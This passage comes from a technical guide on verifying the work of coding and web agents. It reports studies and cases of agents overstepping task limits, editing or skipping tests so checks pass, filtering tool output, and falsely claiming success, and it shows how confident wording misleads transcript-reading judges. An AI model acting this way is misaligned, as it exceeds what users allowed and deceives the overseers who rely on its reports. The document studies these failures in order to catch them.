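excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Here d is the share of code tokens (names, operators and so on) that differ between two versions. The average excess was 0.195. Instructing the model to "keep as much of the original code as possible" reduced it to 0.131 and slightly raised the share of successful repairs. However, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found that models such as GPT-5.1-Codex passed more than 76% of unit tests, but fewer than 45% of their edits were necessary, even with instructions to make minimal changes. The verifier therefore still has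 to check for over-editing, even if an instruction can reduce it.

Neither experiment measures how often agents break a limit that matters to the user. In the real sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, agents had gone beyond the stated task in 10.20% of the episodes in which a developer objected. That percentage covers only episodes with an objection, so it isn't a rate per task. Some agents treated a question about the code as permission to change it, while others turned a narrow task into a change to the architecture.

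The two studies of overeager agents measured how often agents overstepped per run on ordinary, non-malicious requests. In the first, which covered 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, the rate ranged from 0.2% to 27.7% depending on the agent and model. In paired scenarios, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the request didn't explicitly state what it could touch, and in none when it did. Stating limits in the request therefore helps, and it also gives the verifier something definite to check.

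*SNARE* found overreach in 19.51% of 10,000 runs, with rates from 4.80% to 57.20% depending on the agent and model. These figures overstate what a typical user would see, because the researchers directed more runs to the scenarios that triggered the most overreach and added small nudges towards it. The agent OpenHands had the lowest rates in the first study, but one of its pairings with a model had the highest rate in the second. The models and scenarios differed, so neither ranking reliably shows which agent is safer.

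### What the diff shows that a summary leaves out

`git diff START` prints every added and removed line in the tracked files. Vercel asks its readers to list the problems a verifier couldn't find if it received only the generator's summary. Any change the summary omits belongs on that list, and changes to the tests are probably the most important.

Suppose an existing test for the filter in the CSV example had failed, and the generator had added one line that makes the test program skip it. The test command would finish without an error, and the report "all tests pass" would seem true. The diff would show the added line. It would also show a deleted test, a changed expected value, or a new setting that excludes a folder from testing, turns off a code-quality rule or lowers the required test coverage. A verifier should check the diff for these edits before it relies on a test result, because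 they change what a pass means.

A program can flag such changes without analyzing what they do. `git diff --no-renames --name-only --diff-filter=MD START -- tests/` lists only the existing test files that the agent modified or deleted. A similar command can list changes to the configuration files for tests and other checks. Flagging every change to the tests folder would be too broad, since 81.5% of the SWE-bench Verified patches that Goel and colleagues studied edited a test file, and many of these edits were useful. In a subset of the tasks, the agents' added tests caught 68.1% of artificially inserted bugs, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files. The `git diff` command doesn't show whether a modified test has become weaker, so someone has to read the changed lines.

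The generator is a poor choice as that reader. Goel and colleagues asked models to justify each part of their own final diff and drop what they couldn't justify. The models found only 35.5% of the unneeded code, although 65.7% of what they dropped was unneeded. A program that removed each block in turn and reran the agent's tests and the repository's existing tests found 67.3%, but only 46.3% of its removals were correct, and 10.9% of the trimmed patches no longer solved the task. The two methods covered different sets of patches, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. The program seems best used to list suspicious blocks for a reviewer, since removing them automatically would break too much working code.

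Diffs are also limited because they show only what changed. When an agent raised a default search limit to 20,000, for example, the diff would have shown the edited line but not the search page's unchanged code, which still requested 100 results. The verifier needs access to the whole repository to trace a changed line to the code that uses it.

### The CSV export

For the CSV task, suppose the harness records the folder `/work/shop`, the starting commit and a clean status before the agent begins. It also logs the folder in which each command runs. If the log shows that the tests ran in `/work/shop-old`, the verifier discards the result, however many tests passed, and reruns the tests in the right folder.

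It then compares the files:

| Set | Contents |
|---|---|
| D, changed | `orders/page.js`, `orders/export.js`, `billing/invoice.js` |
| A, allowed | Everything outside `billing/` |
| R, required | `orders/page.js` |
| D ∖ A, overreach | `billing/invoice.js` |
| R ∖ D, missing work | Empty |

Editing the billing file is enough to fail the work, even if the edit improved the file, because the user had ruled out any change there. The empty last row means only that the agent edited the orders page. The button is still off-screen on a phone, and the export still contains every row. Both faults are in files the agent was allowed to change.

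## Deterministic checks on build, tests, stored state and rendering

The scope check on the CSV task catches the edited billing file, but it misses the unfiltered rows and the button that phone users can't reach. A verifier has to run the software to find those faults. The checks below are all deterministic, but passing them often proves less than people assume.

| Check | What runs | What counts as a pass | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
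|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | The project's build command | Exit code 0 | The code compiles and its parts fit together | Whether the code does what the user asked |
| Existing tests | The full test suite, on the old and new code | Every test that passed before still passes | The behaviour those tests cover still works | Behaviour that no test covers, including new features |
| New test | A test of the requested behaviour, on the old and new code | It fails on the old code and passes on the new | The change affects what the test measures | Other inputs and conditions |
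| Stored state | A new query to the database or server | The expected records exist and the protected ones are unchanged | The action took effect | Whether the expected records are what the user wanted |
| Rendering | A browser at stated window sizes | The element is inside the window and responds to a click, with no new errors | A user can reach and use the element at those sizes | Other sizes, and whether the page looks right |

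### Rerunning the checks from a clean checkout

The verifier should run the tests itself even if the generator's log shows a passing run, because the generator may have edited the code afterwards. The tests may also have passed only because of something in the generator's folder, such as uncommitted files, a package it installed by hand, or output from an earlier build.

For a clean checkout, the verifier downloads the commit into an empty folder, installs the packages from the lock file, builds the project and runs the tests. In a JavaScript project, `npm ci` installs the exact versions in the lock file and stops with an error if that file doesn't match the project's package list. The verifier should take the test command from the starting commit, since the generator could have changed it.

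*From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) describes a similar system for old bugs. One agent sets up an environment for a past version of a project, runs the existing tests and records the settings, command and results. A judge then checks that the set-up didn't change the program, the tests or the selection of tests. If the run passes, the system repeats the recorded command in a fresh container, an isolated environment with nothing left over from the agent's session. The judge is necessary because repeating a badly chosen command in a fresh container doesn't correct it.

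A clean run is also evidence only about the environment it ran in. In case r4130 from Yang and colleagues, an agent reported pushing a fix for a check that was failing on Windows. After more attempted repairs, the user wrote that the check was "still failing in CI" (continuous integration, which runs a project's checks automatically) and offered to move the session to a Windows machine. The check might have passed every time on a clean Linux checkout.

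### Exit codes and filtered output

When a command finishes, it returns a number called an exit code. By convention, 0 means success and any other number means failure. The exit code is a better basis for a verdict than the printed text, but it is easy to lose.

When a failed check returns exit code 0, which signals success, the usual cause is a pipe, which sends one command's output to another. By default, the shell returns only the last command's exit code. So `npm test | tail -5`, which prints the last five lines of a test run, returns 0 even if tests failed, because `tail` succeeded. In bash, `set -o pipefail` makes the pipeline fail if any command in it fails. Adding `|| true` to a command makes it return 0 even when it fails.

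In case r6827, an agent ran Biome, a tool that checks JavaScript code for errors and formatting, and kept only the output lines containing "Checked". The only line left was "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied.", and the agent reported "All clean." That line means that Biome checked 236 files and changed none of them. A later run found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print this summary alongside error messages, which the agent's filter would have removed.

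A verifier that read the log would have seen only the same single line. Rerunning Biome without the filter and reading its exit code would have settled the question. Agents have a good reason to shorten output, since long logs fill the context window. The harness can give the agent a short version and save the full output and exit code for the verifier.

### Skipped and unreliable tests

An exit code of 0 doesn't show that any test ran to completion. For example, pytest, a widely used test program for Python, returns 5 if it finds no tests but 0 if it finds some and skips them all. The verifier therefore needs the result of each test. Let P₀ be the set of tests that pass on the starting commit and P₁ the set that pass on the new one:

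lost passes = P₀ ∖ P₁

A skipped, deleted or renamed test ends up in this set even when the exit code is 0. Some of these changes are legitimate, so a reviewer should look at any test the agent deleted or renamed. If a reliable test in the set ran and failed, the work fails the check.

An unreliable test can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code, often because it depends on timing or a network connection. Even rare random failures add up in a large suite. If each of 200 tests fails at random once in 1,000 runs, the chance of at least one failure in a run is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, even if the code is correct.

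Rerunning the suite until it passes removes these false rejections, but it also lets real faults through. If a fault appears in half of all runs, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one of three runs will miss it. It is safer to set the number of runs in advance, use the same number on both commits and keep every result. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) ran two test suites three times on each patch in its sample, and all 90 patches in the final set gave the same result every time. But all of these patches came from the web framework Django, and other projects may have less reliable tests.

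### A test that fails before the change

Tests that already passed on the old code can't show that the agent fixed a bug. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) gives two examples in which a review step broke a working fix. The revised patch for Sphinx, a documentation tool, lost part of the fix. The one for SymPy, a maths library, read a variable before assigning it a value. Both revised patches failed the test for the reported bug but passed all the tests that had passed before the fix (40 for Sphinx and 25 for SymPy). An earlier tally had counted both as solved.

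The verifier therefore needs a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. According to *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026), this criterion comes from the 2024 benchmark SWT-Bench, which found that filtering agents' patches with such tests made the accepted patches much more likely to be correct. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) says that every task in SWE-bench Verified must have at least one such test.

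If the test passes on both the old and new code, it doesn't detect the problem. If it fails on both, either the work is incomplete or the test is wrong. A test can also fail on the old code just because of a typo or a missing package, so *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* also examines why the tests failed and what the commits changed.

Goel and colleagues found that agents wrote most of their tests after the fix, and that few runs showed a test failing and then passing. The verifier can check whether a new test fails without the fix by copying it into a clean checkout of the starting commit and running it there.

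For a new feature, however, a test's failure on the old code says very little about whether the test is good. Any test that clicks "Export CSV" fails on the starting commit because the button doesn't exist yet. A test that only checks whether a file downloads would meet the criterion and still miss the unfiltered rows. To find out whether a test can detect a missing filter, the verifier has to remove the filter from working code and see whether the test fails. Breaking code on purpose to check its tests is called mutation testing.

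*SWE Atlas* (2026) used this method on tests written by agents. In one task, the researchers replaced the body of a function that processes email rules with `return 0`, so that it did nothing. GPT-5.4 had written a test that ran the function on messages the function had already seen. The test checked for a result of 0, no calls to the mail server and two messages still in the mailbox, and the broken function met all three conditions. The reference tests required the function to mark, delete or move messages, which it could not do without a visible effect.

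Still, agents' tests in the mutation experiment by Goel and colleagues caught 22.7% of the artificial bugs that the benchmark's own tests had missed.

Even a good test may cover only one form of a bug, and *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* warns that this can lead an agent to write a partial fix. In case r5362 from Yang and colleagues, an agent had to keep certain saved sessions out of a list. Its filter passed the recorded tests but did nothing if the current commit contained a checkpoint.

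### Patches that pass tests and are still wrong

*Done, But Still Working* (2026) compared agents' own tests with a benchmark's hidden tests. It examined 893 runs by one model, Qwen3.6-27B, at the point where the agent's own test first passed.

| What the agent had tested | Share of runs | Patches that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| The file or module that holds the hidden tests | 52% | 72% |
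| Other tests in the repository | 21% | 60% |
| Only a script of its own | 5% | 60% |
| Could not be classified | 22% | 70% |

A pass was better evidence when the tests were the right ones, but 28% of the patches in that group still failed. More time rarely helped. In one of the harnesses, 25–34% of runs that passed a self-test had a failing patch at that point, and only 2–6% later reached a passing one.

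Hidden tests can also miss errors. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that some incorrect patches passed all of a project's developer-written tests. It attributed 36.4% of the patches that were certainly incorrect to faulty extra changes in behaviour.

Stricter tests can reject correct work. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* labelled a patch as wrong if it passed the SWE-bench Verified tests but failed a stricter suite called SWE-ABS. The authors then checked their 90 patches with the help of language models and changed 11 labels. Eight patches labelled wrong were correct. In seven of them, the stricter test required a detail that the issue had never specified, such as the name of a helper function, and in the eighth the test was broken. Three patches labelled correct were wrong because they mishandled an input that no test covered.

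In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), models from two families judge each passing patch, but the researchers count it as a false positive only if they can also run a counterexample, a specific case in which the patch misbehaves. They left 172 patches undetermined because both model families had called them incorrect but there was no working counterexample.

A counterexample becomes a new test only if the original code and the reference solution pass it, the wrong patch fails it, and every passing patch that isn't a false positive also passes it. The last condition removes tests that accept only one way of writing the solution, but it requires other good patches to compare against. Mostly because they had no such patches, 81 tasks with false positives got no new tests. A verifier checking a single piece of work usually has no other good solutions to compare it with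 either.

Project maintainers apply standards that tests don't measure. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 agent-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, without knowing which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so some rejections were a matter of opinion. After adjusting for this, roughly half of the agent patches that passed the benchmark's tests would still not have been merged. The maintainers' reasons ranged from poor style to a failure to fix the reported problem. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and the agents had no chance to respond to feedback.

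A merge doesn't prove that a change is correct either. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) reran 30 merged changes that agents had made to speed up software, all of which included a change to the tests. Eighteen met the researchers' criterion for delivering the claimed improvement, three improved speed by less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or slowed the software. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs the tests didn't cover.

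In one change, an agent claimed to have cut a scheduling function's run time from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. It added a test with a limit of 2 seconds, and a maintainer suggested 1 second instead. The project merged the change 1.1 hours after the agent proposed it, and nobody reported rerunning the measurement. A test with a 1-second limit passes whether the function takes 70 milliseconds or 900. To check the claimed speedup, a verifier has to time the old and new code several times on the same machine, because run times vary for reasons unrelated to the change.

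### Reading the stored state back

When an agent changes a database or uses a website, its success message doesn't prove that the task succeeded. In the motivating example from Yang and colleagues, a user's program complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and reported "This ensures tables exist", but the same errors came back after a restart. The code had discarded every block of SQL database commands because each began with a comment. A query listing the tables in the database would have exposed the failure immediately.

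*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents respond when a website gives them false information. The researchers built working copies of seven kinds of website, including a shop, an email service and a brokerage, and wrote 519 tasks. Each agent attempted every task on the normal site and again with a planted fault. A program based the score on the final state of the site's data, not on the agent's claims.

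In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to the shop. It submitted the return and received a forged HTTP 200 response, which normally means that a web request succeeded, but the request had never reached the shop. The agent declared the task finished at step 5 without checking the order's status. It completed the same task on the normal site.

Six agents encountered forged successes in 504 runs and failed 70% of those runs, with failure rates from 62% to 94% depending on the model. The forged messages didn't cause all of these failures, because the published pass rates imply that the agents failed about 44% of all tasks on the normal sites, and some of the altered versions combined several faults. In a smaller experiment that isolates the effect better, the researchers raised the number of forged responses from zero to three, and the pass rates of all three agents fell at each step.

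These agents already had instructions to "verify the task is actually complete" before reporting, but across all kinds of planted fault, 54–85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed, depending on the agent. Real websites fail less often than these did, so the figures don't describe ordinary use. The same faults lowered people's pass rate by 10.0 percentage points on a first attempt, compared with an average of 22.9 for the six agents.

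The remedy is to read the record back. Web programs normally send changes with one type of request, such as POST, and read data with another, GET. After adding an item to a shopping cart, the verifier fetches the cart and looks for the item. It should use a new browser session or query the database directly, because the open page may display a local copy that never reached the server. Some of the planted faults in the study also returned out-of-date data, so one read through the website isn't always enough.

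The verifier also has to compare the right things. Yin and colleagues give each task a list of required changes and a list of data that must stay the same:

score = weighted share of required changes made − penalties for forbidden changes

The score ranges from 0 to 1, and a run passes only if it scores 1 with no penalty. Suppose the task is to mark five unread invoice emails as read. A run that marks only four earns partial credit but fails, and a run that marks all five plus an unrelated email also fails. A check that only counted newly read emails would accept any five messages. The two lists serve the same purpose for records as the required and allowed sets do for files.

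The criterion must also specify the final status. In a brokerage task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to sell one holding and buy another with the proceeds. The site returned a forged success response with the status "pending". The agent reported that it had sold all 92 shares and placed both orders, but no trade had gone through. A rule that accepted any sign of an order on the page would also have counted the task as complete.

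### Mechanical checks on a rendered page

A browser-automation tool such as Playwright, which Yin and colleagues used to run their sites, can open a page at a chosen window size, inspect it and click on it. The verifier needs to set the size explicitly. In the same study, the screenshot-based agents used windows 1,024, 1,280 or 1,600 pixels wide, as the model providers recommended. A verifier with those defaults would never check a phone layout. It could load the page at widths of 375, 768 and 1,280 pixels, roughly those of a phone, a tablet and a laptop.

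While the page loads, the verifier records browser console errors and failed requests. The page passes if it produces no errors beyond those from the starting commit. This catches a script that crashes, but a page can display the wrong orders without producing an error.

Next, the verifier looks for the element by its role and label, for example a button named "Export CSV". Finding it in the page's code isn't enough, because the page may hide it. Playwright has a test for visibility, but it counts an element as visible if it has a size and the page's styling doesn't hide it. A button beyond the edge of the window meets that definition. The verifier needs a separate rule for position. If x is the distance from the left edge of the window to the button, w is the button's width and W is the window's width, the button fits horizontally when:

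x ≥ 0 and x + w ≤ W

The vertical position needs a looser rule, since people expect to scroll down a page.

The verifier also has to check that the button works. Yin and colleagues planted faults that included overlays that intercept clicks and buttons that do nothing when clicked. Playwright catches the overlays because it checks that nothing covers a button before clicking it. To catch a button that does nothing, the verifier has to check for the result of the click, such as a downloaded file. The position check should come before the click check because Playwright scrolls to an element before clicking it. On a page that scrolls sideways, it can therefore click a button that a phone user might never find.

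A program can also compare a screenshot with an earlier one, pixel by pixel:

changed share = pixels that differ by more than a set tolerance ÷ all pixels

Screenshot comparison works well for pages that should stay the same. It needs the same browser, fonts and test data on every run, because even a different date on the page changes the image. Allowing a small share of pixels to differ avoids such false rejections but can hide a real fault. A window of 1,280 by 720 pixels contains 921,600 pixels, so a 1% allowance is 9,216 pixels. A button measuring 96 by 32 pixels covers only 3,072, so it could disappear without causing the check to fail.

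Image comparison can't determine whether a change is an improvement. The CSV task requires a new button, so the page has to look different, and there is no earlier image of the correct result. A program can still check whether two elements overlap, whether text runs past the edge of its box, or whether the contrast between text and background is above a set minimum. A person, or a model that examines the screenshot, has to judge whether the button looks out of place or the page has become cluttered, because a program has no fixed rule for either.

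### The CSV export

Suppose the verifier checks out the agent's commit in an empty folder and fills the test database with five orders, three paid and two cancelled. It opens the orders page at two widths, sets the filter to "paid" and clicks the button.

| Check | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Exit code 0 | Pass |
| Existing tests | No lost passes | Pass |
| Console | No new errors | Pass |
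| Button position, 1,280 pixels wide | From 1,084 to 1,180 pixels | Pass |
| Button position, 375 pixels wide | From 412 to 508 pixels | Fail |
| Exported rows with the filter on "paid" | Five orders, expected three | Fail |

The first three checks pass even though the work has two serious faults. At phone width, the button begins 37 pixels beyond the right edge of the window, so it fails the position rule without anyone looking at the page. The verifier checks the export by comparing the order numbers in the file with those of the three paid orders, because a row count alone could pass a file containing the wrong three.

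Both failures depend on decisions that someone made before the program ran, one to use a 375-pixel width and the other about what counts as "only the filtered rows". If the filter matches 300 orders and the page displays 50 at a time, the user might want all 300 in the file or only the 50 on screen. A program can test for either number, but it can't work out which one the user meant.

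## Checks that need a model

A verifier needs a model to interpret "only the filtered rows" independently, because no rule written in advance covers what this particular user meant.

### Questions no fixed rule settles

A verifier may need a model to interpret ambiguous wording or to check that the agent's work is complete. Users mix requirements with background and afterthoughts, so a program can't reliably count the requirements, let alone tell whether the agent met them all.

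An agent may also deliver a substitute. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, discuss a user who asks for a restaurant table through the booking site Resy and gets one through OpenTable. They assume the user mainly wants the table and would accept the other site unless the request ruled it out. They also assume users would forgive rounding $5.95 to $6, but not buying a warranty they never asked for. Another verifier could reasonably be built on different assumptions.

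Fixed rules often reject good work when a task has several acceptable results. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two models reviewed every run, and people reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task but the benchmark's checker had rejected it. In another 4.7%, the task was broken or impossible.

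The false rejections depended on what the checker looked at. WebArena, which matches answers, web addresses and page content, wrongly rejected 5 of 23 runs. In one, the agent had correctly listed five book recommendations. WorkArena checks particular records and fields in a database, and the reviewers found no wrong verdicts among its 24 runs. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) also audited the runs that a benchmark's scripts had accepted, and found no false acceptances. One of its two annotators found 37 false rejections and the other found 35. These happened mainly because tasks had several valid solutions or ambiguous descriptions.

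### Splitting the request into criteria

A semantic check starts by splitting the request into acceptance criteria. "Is this work correct?" combines several questions, and a model may answer only the one that stands out. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) scored coding agents' runs on three narrower questions: whether the run met the task's requirements, whether the output had the expected form, and whether the logs showed errors. Averaging the three scores gave 78.3% accuracy, compared with 75.2–76.4% for each score alone.

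Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the improvement in their verifier's agreement with people to better criteria, though they call this evidence anecdotal. Their early lists had several faults:

- The model added requirements that the user had never stated.
- Criteria overlapped, so one mistake cost the agent points several times.
- Some criteria applied only under a condition. If the request is to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has none, the agent can't satisfy both halves.
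- When one model call both wrote and scored the list, it fitted the criteria to what the agent had done.

They now write the criteria from the task alone, before the verifier sees the run. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lets the verifier inspect the app first. The verifier can't tell from a request to save a note where the app stores its notes, so without inspecting the app it may look in the wrong folder. But every mandatory criterion still has to follow from the request. The verifier uses the folder only to know where to look, and doesn't fail the agent for saving the note somewhere else.

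When VeriCUA works from a recording, it reads the agent's steps before it writes the criteria, so it risks fitting the criteria to what the agent did, which Rosset and colleagues wanted to avoid. Neither group directly compared writing the criteria before reading the steps with writing them after. A verifier could write the criteria from the request and then inspect the app only to decide where to find the evidence.

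### Finding evidence and recording a status

For each criterion, the verifier then decides what evidence would show that the work meets it, and looks for that evidence. VeriCUA separates observations of the system from the agent's own statements. A saved file, a database row or a screenshot taken after an action can establish that a criterion is met, but the verifier can use the agent's completion message only to decide where to look.

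Each criterion ends up as met, unmet or not established. On a live system, VeriCUA marks a criterion as met after one confirmation from stored data, and as unmet after two separate checks have contradicted it. The overall verdict follows from a fixed rule:

- Accept the work if every mandatory criterion is met.
- Reject it if any mandatory criterion is unmet.
- Otherwise, leave it undecided.

In the CSV example, the record might look like this before the verifier reruns the tests:

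| Acceptance criterion | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The orders page has an "Export CSV" button | In a window 375 pixels wide, the button starts at pixel 412 | Unmet, if phone users count |
| The export contains only the filtered rows | With the filter on "paid", the file also contains two cancelled orders | Unmet |
| The billing folder stays as it was | The diff shows an edit to `billing/invoice.js` | Unmet |
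| The existing tests pass | The only test run took place in `/work/shop-old` | Not established |

The condition in the first row belongs in the record because the user never mentioned phones. The last row shows why the third status is useful. An unmet criterion needs a repair, while one that is not established needs another check or a question to the user. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) uses only two statuses, and its verifier, Sauron, marks a criterion as unmet if it runs out of budget. This prevents doubtful work from being accepted, but it can send the generator looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

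A verifier can also misreport its own evidence. In Sauron, one model investigates and proposes a claim, citing the exact location of its evidence, such as the field holding a savings goal of $20,000. A program retrieves the content at that location and compares exact values. If the claim needs interpretation, a separate model call judges it, seeing only the claim and the cited passage. This is similar to how FaithDetector compares claims with logs, but it checks the verifier's own claims. Turning the check off lowered Sauron's F1 score for finding unmet criteria from 0.96 to 0.93 but cut its cost by 40%.

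### Turning a criterion into a test

Once a model has interpreted a criterion, a program can often test it. Let V be the set of order numbers visible on the page with the filter on, and E the set of order numbers in the exported file. If "only the filtered rows" means the rows the user can see, the work passes when E = V. If it fails, the differences show what went wrong:

unwanted rows = E ∖ V

missing rows = V ∖ E

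If there are three paid orders and two cancelled ones, and the filter is set to "paid", V has three members and E has five. The test fails because E ∖ V contains the two cancelled orders. The harness can run the same test after every revision without calling a model again.

The three paid orders fit on one page, so this failure doesn't depend on whether the user wanted every matching order or only those on screen. To find out which the agent chose, the verifier could load 60 paid orders into a table that displays 50 at a time. A file with 60 orders would fit the first reading, and a file with 50 would fit the second. If nothing in the request or the existing site favours either reading, the criterion is not established and the user has to choose.

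A set comparison ignores repeated rows, so a file that listed every paid order twice would pass. Comparing sorted lists of order numbers would catch this. The test also works only if the page's filter is correct. If the page wrongly displayed cancelled orders, E and V could match and both be wrong, so the verifier should also compare them with the results of a database query for paid orders.

### What the verifier should receive

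A verifier needs the request in the user's own words, including later corrections, even though Song's reviewers did worse when they saw the request. The verifier also needs the diff and a running copy of the artifact.

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that the verifier should work in the same environment as the agent, with the files in their original formats. Converting a spreadsheet to text, for example, can lose its formulas. Their verifier, Gandalf, decides for each criterion which files to open and which commands to run. It works on a temporary copy under a separate user account, so it can't alter what it is judging. A CSV verifier would need a disposable copy too, because it has to click the button.

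One comparison tested Gandalf against Archipelago, which reads a text version of the files that changed. On 24 investment-banking tasks, Gandalf was wrong on 9.2% of criteria and Archipelago on 10.3%. On 24 personal-assistant tasks, where success often depended on whether a message or calendar entry existed, Gandalf was wrong on 5.3% and Archipelago on 21.8%. One would expect this larger gap if a text snapshot misses changes that the agent's tools made, but the two systems differ in other ways too.

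The work report gives the verifier claims to test, but it can also bias the verdict. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of failed customer-service runs so that an admission of failure became a confident claim of success. Nothing else in the transcripts changed, but two judge models each changed their verdict to "completed" on 11 of 45 runs. As a precaution, the verifier can assess the artifact before seeing the report. If the user only asked a question, however, the agent's answer is the artifact, so the verifier needs it from the start.

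Developers usually withhold the generator's transcript because its explanations could lead the verifier to the same mistake, but some criteria concern how the agent worked. One of Sauron's test criteria requires the agent to consult a particular bank account before reporting a total, and the finished report can't show whether it did. Without the transcript, Sauron's F1 fell by 0.15, the largest drop from any change its developers tried. They tested this partly on runs with planted faults, many of them visible only in the transcript, so the loss on ordinary work is probably smaller.

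A verifier needs more than access to the transcript. Sanayei and colleagues built 637 pairs of runs, one faulty and one clean, and scored each verifier by its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate. With the full transcript, Gandalf's score rose from 0.09 to 0.67, while Sauron scored 0.95. But when an agent's claim contradicted the stored data, Gandalf with the transcript scored −0.27, meaning it flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones. Sauron, which searches the transcript for specific events and compares them with the stored data, scored 0.90 on these cases. The team that built Sauron also designed this test, so the test may favour it.

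For most work, the verifier could start without the transcript and search the tool calls and their output when a criterion requires them. It rarely needs the generator's reasoning.

### Judges that only read transcripts

Advani's study of false success is often relevant to this choice because it used two benchmarks to test models that judged completion from a record of the run and could not inspect the system.

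The first, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. A program compares the final state of each run with the expected one. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight model families, and 1,730 of those runs had failed. A text-matching rule sorted the failures by their closing messages. It counted a message with a phrase such as "successfully" as a false success, one with a phrase such as "I cannot" as an honest failure, and one with both or neither as ambiguous. The rule agreed with human labels on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

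In AppWorld, coding agents operate simulated apps for email, payments and shopping, and record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Advani used 1,879 failed runs from the two agent designs that sometimes recorded a failure. The recorded labels don't depend on the wording of a message, but the models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are old.

| Setting | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
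|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| tau2-bench, retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| tau2-bench, telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 75.8% | 24.2% | None |

These figures are shares of failures. Across all tau2-bench runs, including successful ones, the false-success rate was 6.2%. Among failures, it ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action must have worked instead of checking. In the telecom setting, the simulated user can also check the state of the system, which may explain the low rate there. Advani treats this only as a hypothesis because the evidence comes from one such setting with 15 false successes.

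Five models then judged a sample of 295 tau2-bench runs. AUROC measures how well their scores separate false successes from real ones, and 0.5 is chance level.

| Judge | Full transcript | Without the closing message | With the task specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.528 |
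| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.529 |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | Not tested |

Checklists, step-by-step instructions and transcripts stripped of the agent's own words gave results between 0.458 and 0.605, and no combination exceeded 0.65. Confident wording seems to be one reason for the low results. Three of the judges gave runs with confident closing language average failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower than runs that admitted failure, and the rewriting experiment is consistent with this. On AppWorld, where judges saw only lists of the agent's calls to the apps, the best AUROC was 0.54. Advani concludes that the judges took long, complex sequences of actions as a sign of success.

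Simple text classifiers did better. They count words and pairs of words, and learn from labelled runs which ones correlate with false success. On tau2-bench tasks absent from their training data, they reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85. On AppWorld, a classifier using the sequence of calls reached 0.95.

However, the AppWorld comparison doesn't support the conclusion. All 1,879 runs had failed, so a perfect judge of whether the agent completed the task would answer "no" every time. It could give the same score to runs where the agent claimed success and runs where it reported failure, for an AUROC of 0.5. The classifier's AUROC of 0.95 shows that it can predict whether a failed agent will claim success, which a developer could learn by reading the status field.

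Another headline result, that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human review, has a similar problem. When each flagged 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false successes with a precision of 50%, and the judge found 13% with a precision of 58%. These figures reveal how common false successes were in each test set:

share of false successes = share of runs flagged × precision ÷ recall

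False successes make up about 7% of runs in the classifier's test set and 45% in the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can therefore find only 22% of the false successes in its set, so the comparison greatly exaggerates the classifier's advantage.

The tau2-bench AUROC results are stronger evidence, since AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are. The judges' inability to query the database only partly excuses their results, because a careful judge could have compared the expected actions in the task specification with the agent's tool calls in the transcript. The prompts may have discouraged this by asking for a one-line verdict with no other text. The judges were also models from 2024 and 2025.

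The classifiers had the advantage of training on labelled outcomes, but someone has to check the actual state to obtain those labels. Their AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when they trained on airline runs and classified retail runs, or the reverse. In a setting like the one they trained on, they could select runs for closer inspection with little compute, but they can't identify which criterion a run failed. Advani recommends checking the system directly where the stakes are high. The study is good evidence against relying on a judge that only reads the transcript, but it provides little evidence about a verifier that can query the database.

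### Verifiers for computer-use agents

A computer-use agent operates software by clicking, typing and reading the screen. Sun and colleagues compared the verifier VeriCUA with a judge that received observations from the run and gave a verdict in one model call. VeriCUA could also inspect the machine, including its files and databases, after the agent had stopped. VeriCUA, the judge and the agents all used Gemini 3 Flash, so VeriCUA is another useful verifier that shares the generator's model.

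| Benchmark | False acceptance, single-call judge | False acceptance, VeriCUA | Good runs not accepted, single-call judge | Good runs not accepted, VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 15.4% | 7.7% | 30.3% | 12.1% |
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 27.9% | 13.9% | 25.0% | 28.7% |
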